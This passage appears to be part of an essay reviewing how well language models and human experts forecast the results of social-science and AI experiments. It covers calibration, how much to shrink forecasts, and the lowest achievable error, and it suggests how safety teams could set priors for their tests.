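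The AI's stated uncertainty was surprisingly good. For five of the six models, the 80% intervals contained between 75% and 83% of the results, and wider intervals went with larger errors. This is more encouraging than Zou and Liu's experiment, in which a language model's stated uncertainty was unreliable. Registration and random assignment limit selective reporting, but the test set is still somewhat selected because it could not include trials whose results nobody released.

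Having a language model simulate the participants, instead of asking it for the effect directly, has a mixed record. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, had GPT-4 play the respondents in 70 American survey experiments with 469 effects. Its predictions were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, but it systematically overestimated the effects' size. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) reports errors that varied a lot with the intervention, the outcome and the prompt's wording. If a team simulates users to forecast the effect of a warning, for instance, the simulated answers can be realistic even when the estimated effect is wrong.

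### Human experts

*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed 53,298 forecasts for 100 projects, made on a public platform between 2020 and 2024. Results were available for 66 of the projects. On average the forecasters overestimated the effects, but their average forecast was a good guide to which effects would be larger. Academics were slightly more accurate than others, but expertise in the particular field made no difference. More confident forecasters were less accurate.

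Seeing failed trials may help forecasters more than knowing the literature, which could explain why the nudge practitioners forecast the government units' results better than others did, despite the finding about expertise. For a safety team, this suggests asking several people who have run such tests, averaging their answers and giving little weight to how sure they sound. DellaVigna and Vivalt also recommend shrinking the forecasts and giving more weight to people who have forecast well before, which requires a record of their past forecasts.

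### Forecasting AI experiments before running them

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (June 2025) reported that ordinary frontier models did no better than chance at picking the better of two research ideas. Newer models do much better on related tasks. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) collected 288 ideas for changing the code in eight data-science competitions, half meant to improve the score and half to worsen it. They ran every idea and dropped only 19, because of failed runs or unusable predictions, so the sample is close to unselected. The best of five models, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted the direction of the change correctly 82% of the time, and its predictions shared 49% of their variance with the actual changes (R² = 0.49).

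Bansal and colleagues conclude that all the models underestimate large changes. They regressed the predicted changes on the actual ones, and the slope for Opus 5.5 was 0.61, so an actual change of 2 units went with a predicted change of about 1.2. But even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have a slope below 1, because she can't foresee everything that makes a change unusually large. Her slope would equal her R², which here would be 0.49.

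Someone using the forecasts needs the opposite calculation, the average actual change for a given prediction. That slope is R² divided by the published slope, or 0.49 ÷ 0.61 = 0.80 for Opus 5.5, which implies shrinking its predictions by about a fifth. For Kimi K3, the weakest model, the same calculation implies a cut of roughly 40%. On this reading, the models' predictions are too large, as the human forecasters' were.

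Records of earlier experiments improve AI forecasts considerably. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 2,653 experiments on training and running language models to measure how well Claude Opus 5 ranked new experiments by outcome. A score of 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. Giving the model records from the same research setting raised its average score from 0.51 to 0.77. In a separate comparison, records from other settings raised it from 0.63 to 0.73.

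In that second comparison, a simple statistical method that averaged the most similar past experiments reached only 0.36, worse than the language model without any records. For example, the method predicted that a variant of Muon, an algorithm for training models, would help in a new setting because similar changes had helped elsewhere. But the new setting already used Muon, and the variant made the results worse. The language model predicted the loss almost exactly, even without records. A meta-analysis of honesty training could fail in the same way if the next model has already had similar training.

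No forecaster can predict chance error, so a fair comparison also needs an estimate of the lowest achievable error. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had models predict the scores of 1,173 AI experiments. A baseline that repeated the last score had an error of 0.61 on their scale. They reran 24 experiments nine times each and estimated that even perfect knowledge of the true averages would leave an error of at least 0.21. The models closed about half of the gap between these two errors. For a safety test with a standard error of 0.20, the lowest achievable average absolute error is 0.16, so a team shouldn't reject a prior for missing by that much.

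These experiments measured performance, and nobody seems to have published a similar comparison for safety interventions. A safety team could start one with little effort by giving a language model the earlier studies used to set the team's prior, then recording the model's forecast and the prior's forecast before each test.
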